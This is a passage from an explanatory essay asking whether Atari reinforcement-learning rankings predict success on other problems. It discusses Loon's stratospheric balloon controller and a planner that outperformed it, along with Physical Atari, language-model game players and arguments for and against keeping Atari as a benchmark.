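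Oh and colleagues report that their rules matched or beat the best algorithms on several of the benchmarks, and worked with very different observations and actions. This is better evidence of transfer than a list of successful Atari algorithms, because Disco57 was fixed before it was tested on the new suites. But performance improved as they added more varied and complex environments and more experience, so Atari alone did not provide everything needed to produce a general rule. All the test problems were also games or game-like simulations, so the results don't show how the rule would perform on a physical system.

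The experiment took far more computation than most researchers had access to. *GREMLIN* (2026), a much smaller follow-up, reports that Disco57 needed about 600 million steps on each game to reach its best form, or 34 billion in all. Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours, equivalent to about 14 years on one core.

### Steering balloons in the stratosphere

Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons flying about twice as high as airliners. A balloon could only rise or sink, so it moved sideways by finding an altitude where the wind blew the right way. It had to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground, using forecasts that were often wrong and a battery that had to last the night. A decision every three minutes adds up to 960 decisions over two days, and Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep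 Reinforcement Learning*, puts the number of possible plans at around $3^{960}$, or $10^{458}$.

Bellemare, Candido and colleagues used QR-DQN to train a controller that navigates stratospheric balloons (*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, *Nature*, 2020). The algorithm comes from the DQN family, which researchers had developed largely on Atari, but nearly everything else in the system was new.

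| | DQN on Atari | The balloon controller |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Screen images | Wind estimates with their uncertainty, and the balloon's condition |
| Network | Convolutional | Fully connected |
| Actions | Up to 18 joystick events | Rise, sink or stay |
| Time between decisions | 1/15 of a second | About three minutes |
| Training environment | Public emulator | Loon's own simulator |
| Protection against bad decisions | None needed | A separate safety layer |

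The team also built a distributed training system and used data augmentation to create varied training examples from imperfect data. The controller learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. According to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), training took more than a month.

Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, and his colleagues had spent years tuning the existing controller, StationSeeker. The learned controller beat StationSeeker in a flight over Peru in July 2019 and then in a 39-day test over the Pacific with nearly 3,000 flight hours. It kept balloons in range more often and used less power. Loon then used it in normal operation until the company closed in 2021.

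The project is good evidence that an algorithm from Atari research can work on a physical system, but much weaker evidence that Atari rankings can be used to choose the algorithm. The team compared the learned controller with StationSeeker in the air, not with a range of learning algorithms, so a lower-ranked Atari algorithm might have done as well. The team also had years of experience making such algorithms work, unlike outsiders picking a method from a leaderboard. Bellemare had helped create both the ALE and distributional Q-learning, Machado had introduced sticky actions, and Castro and Moitra had built Dopamine.

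Later balloon researchers have not settled on one method either. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists work using QR-DQN, other descendants of DQN, and SAC. It reports that Loon's controller stayed in range about 55% of the time, and a SAC controller on small weather balloons 25% of the time. The balloons and flight conditions differed, so these figures don't show which algorithm is better.

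Greaves and Castro (2022) made a common test possible with *The Balloon Learning Environment*, a public simulator that generates realistic winds and was released with both Loon controllers. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, used it to compare the learned controller with one that needs no training. The new controller simulates the flight ahead, adjusts its planned altitude changes to stay closer to the target, carries out the first few and then plans again. It increased time in range by up to 24%, or 1.8 hours a day. These two figures imply that Loon's learned controller was in range for about 7.5 hours a day in this simulator, or 31% of the time. That is far below its record over the Pacific, where StationSeeker was also known to do very well.

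The *Nature* paper had argued that forecast errors, sparse measurements and the need for quick decisions ruled out conventional control. Pasetsky and colleagues dispute this and complain that earlier balloon papers compared learning only with simple hand-written rules. Their planner had the advantage of using a copy of the simulator's own physics, but it still beat the learned controller when it used a simplified model of the balloon and winds. The planner was tested only in simulation, and it needs more computation during flight than Loon's controller, which did most of its computation in advance. Even so, the result suggests that someone who chooses a method from an Atari ranking could miss the best one for their problem, because it may not be in the ranking at all.

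### Other uses, and the missing failures

MuZero, which has one of the highest Atari scores, has also been used outside games. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mankowitz, Broshear and colleagues (2022) used it to decide how heavily to compress parts of a video, aiming for the best possible picture within a file-size limit. Existing methods had difficulty with this limit because some videos are much harder to fit under it than others, so the researchers designed a new reward that made the agent compete with its own earlier results. At the same measured quality, the compressed files were on average 6.28% smaller than those from the compression software's standard method.

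Castro lists ten organisations or projects that have used reinforcement learning, including Lyft for matching drivers with riders, Siemens for adjusting gas turbines, Amazon for managing stock, and the Loon balloons. He believes that most or all of them needed a team of specialists. He quotes Lyft's researchers, who say their system required "extensive engineering work, practical RL expertise, realistic simulators, and parameter tuning". *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the DreamerV3 paper, also says that moving an algorithm from video games to robots takes substantial effort, expertise and computation.

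A list of successes can't show how often the approach fails. Companies have little reason to write about projects they abandon, and even if they did, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the wrong algorithm, bad tuning or a poor simulator. So nobody can calculate how much a high Atari ranking improves the odds of success.

Keeping the game the same would make it easier to find out what a physical system changes. *Physical Atari*, in which a robot moves a real joystick while a camera watches the screen, reports a delay of about 165 milliseconds between an image appearing and the joystick responding. That is about ten frames, or two and a half of the usual agent steps, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. In the emulator, the game waits for the agent. The researchers also changed the agent, giving it a running average of colour camera images instead of a frame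 stack, along with a summary of its own recent actions.

The agent learned directly on the robot in six games, over about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. However, even small differences between the conditions of training and use could sharply reduce a policy's score. Researchers could use the platform for a clean test of rankings by running the same algorithms on the same games in the emulator and on the robot. But a physical game can't run faster than 60 frames a second, so a single standard run would take 38 days.

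### Players that have read about the game

Game scores are harder to interpret when a language model plays, because its training data can include information about a famous game, such as Pokémon Red. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote Python programs that play Atari games. The model received a list of the objects on the screen, with their types, positions and speeds. After each episode, it revised its program based on what had happened. On Pong, one program steered the paddle towards the ball's current position and scored -8. The next version steered towards the ball's predicted position and scored +18.

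It reached that score after 25,312 steps in the game. The programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps, and on three when it had 20 million. These comparisons count only steps in the game and leave out the model's training data, which presumably included descriptions of Pong. If those descriptions helped it play Pong, it may have no such advantage in a warehouse or on a balloon. The scores were also the best from up to 20 episodes per run, and 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far.

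ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games released in 2026, reduces the advantage of already knowing a game. The player receives no instructions, has to work out the controls and the goal, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested four versions of one coding agent on the 25 public games. A stronger language model or more reasoning often raised the score more than changing the agent's design did, and the order of the designs varied between models. The newest model completed every public level with two of the designs, but it came out after the games, so Rodionov does not treat this as evidence about unseen ones. Even with that language model, the design that checked its model of the game against recorded play scored higher and needed less reasoning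 effort to finish every level.

For such players, a ranking applies to a combination of model, software and reasoning budget, so it can't simply be read as a ranking of learning algorithms the way a comparison of DQN with Rainbow can.

### Whether to keep using Atari

Castro accepts that Atari may have outlived its use if the aim is only to play Atari well, but he wants to keep it for studying how agents learn. He argues that researchers have focused too much on whether an agent beats its rivals and too little on why, and that this is one reason their methods transfer poorly. Atari suits the study of why agents succeed because researchers know the games well, and because the games vary widely and were made by people outside the field. Researchers can also alter the games to isolate a particular difficulty, for example by hiding part of the screen. Castro adds that reviewers understand a result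 on a video game more easily than one on stratospheric balloons.

On this view, researchers should look for a pattern among the games where an algorithm gains or loses. Castro also argues that language models haven't made games irrelevant, since those models rest on decades of research that did not have them in mind. He expects insights from Atari to help with the reinforcement learning now used to train language models. But the paper's experiments are all on Atari, so they can't test this or show whether understanding gained there transfers better than rankings do.

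The case for problem-specific benchmarks starts from what the user needs. Voelcker and colleagues distinguish a benchmark, which stands in for a wider class of problems, from a simulator that an engineer builds for one particular robot. An engineer who cares about that robot can compare candidates on it directly. The balloon simulator shows the advantage, because it let a planning method compete on equal terms with a learned one. A ranking of Atari agents would not have included the planning method. Castro helped build that simulator, so the two positions are less opposed than they sound.

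Problem-specific benchmarks also have drawbacks. Someone must build an accurate simulator, which may be the hardest part of the project, and results on one problem may not help predict results on the next. Benchmark designers may also favour the methods they already use. Loon's researchers released their simulator with their own controller, but because the simulator was public, another group was able to show that a different approach did better.

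A third option is to test abilities separately. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Osband and colleagues describe bsuite's small tasks as "unit tests", a software engineering term for checks on one part of a program. A team whose problem depends on memory could look at the memory tests and ignore the average. This works only if the team knows which abilities its problem demands. Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to develop measurable properties for matching problems to abilities. They name the effective horizon as a promising example, but nobody can calculate it for full-length Atari games.

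Much of this dispute depends on whether explanations transfer to other problems better than rankings do. Researchers could test this by using Atari to explain why one algorithm learns faster than another, predicting from the explanation which would do better on the balloon simulator, and only then running both there. If such predictions were right more often than simply choosing the algorithm with the higher Atari score, Castro's case would be much stronger.
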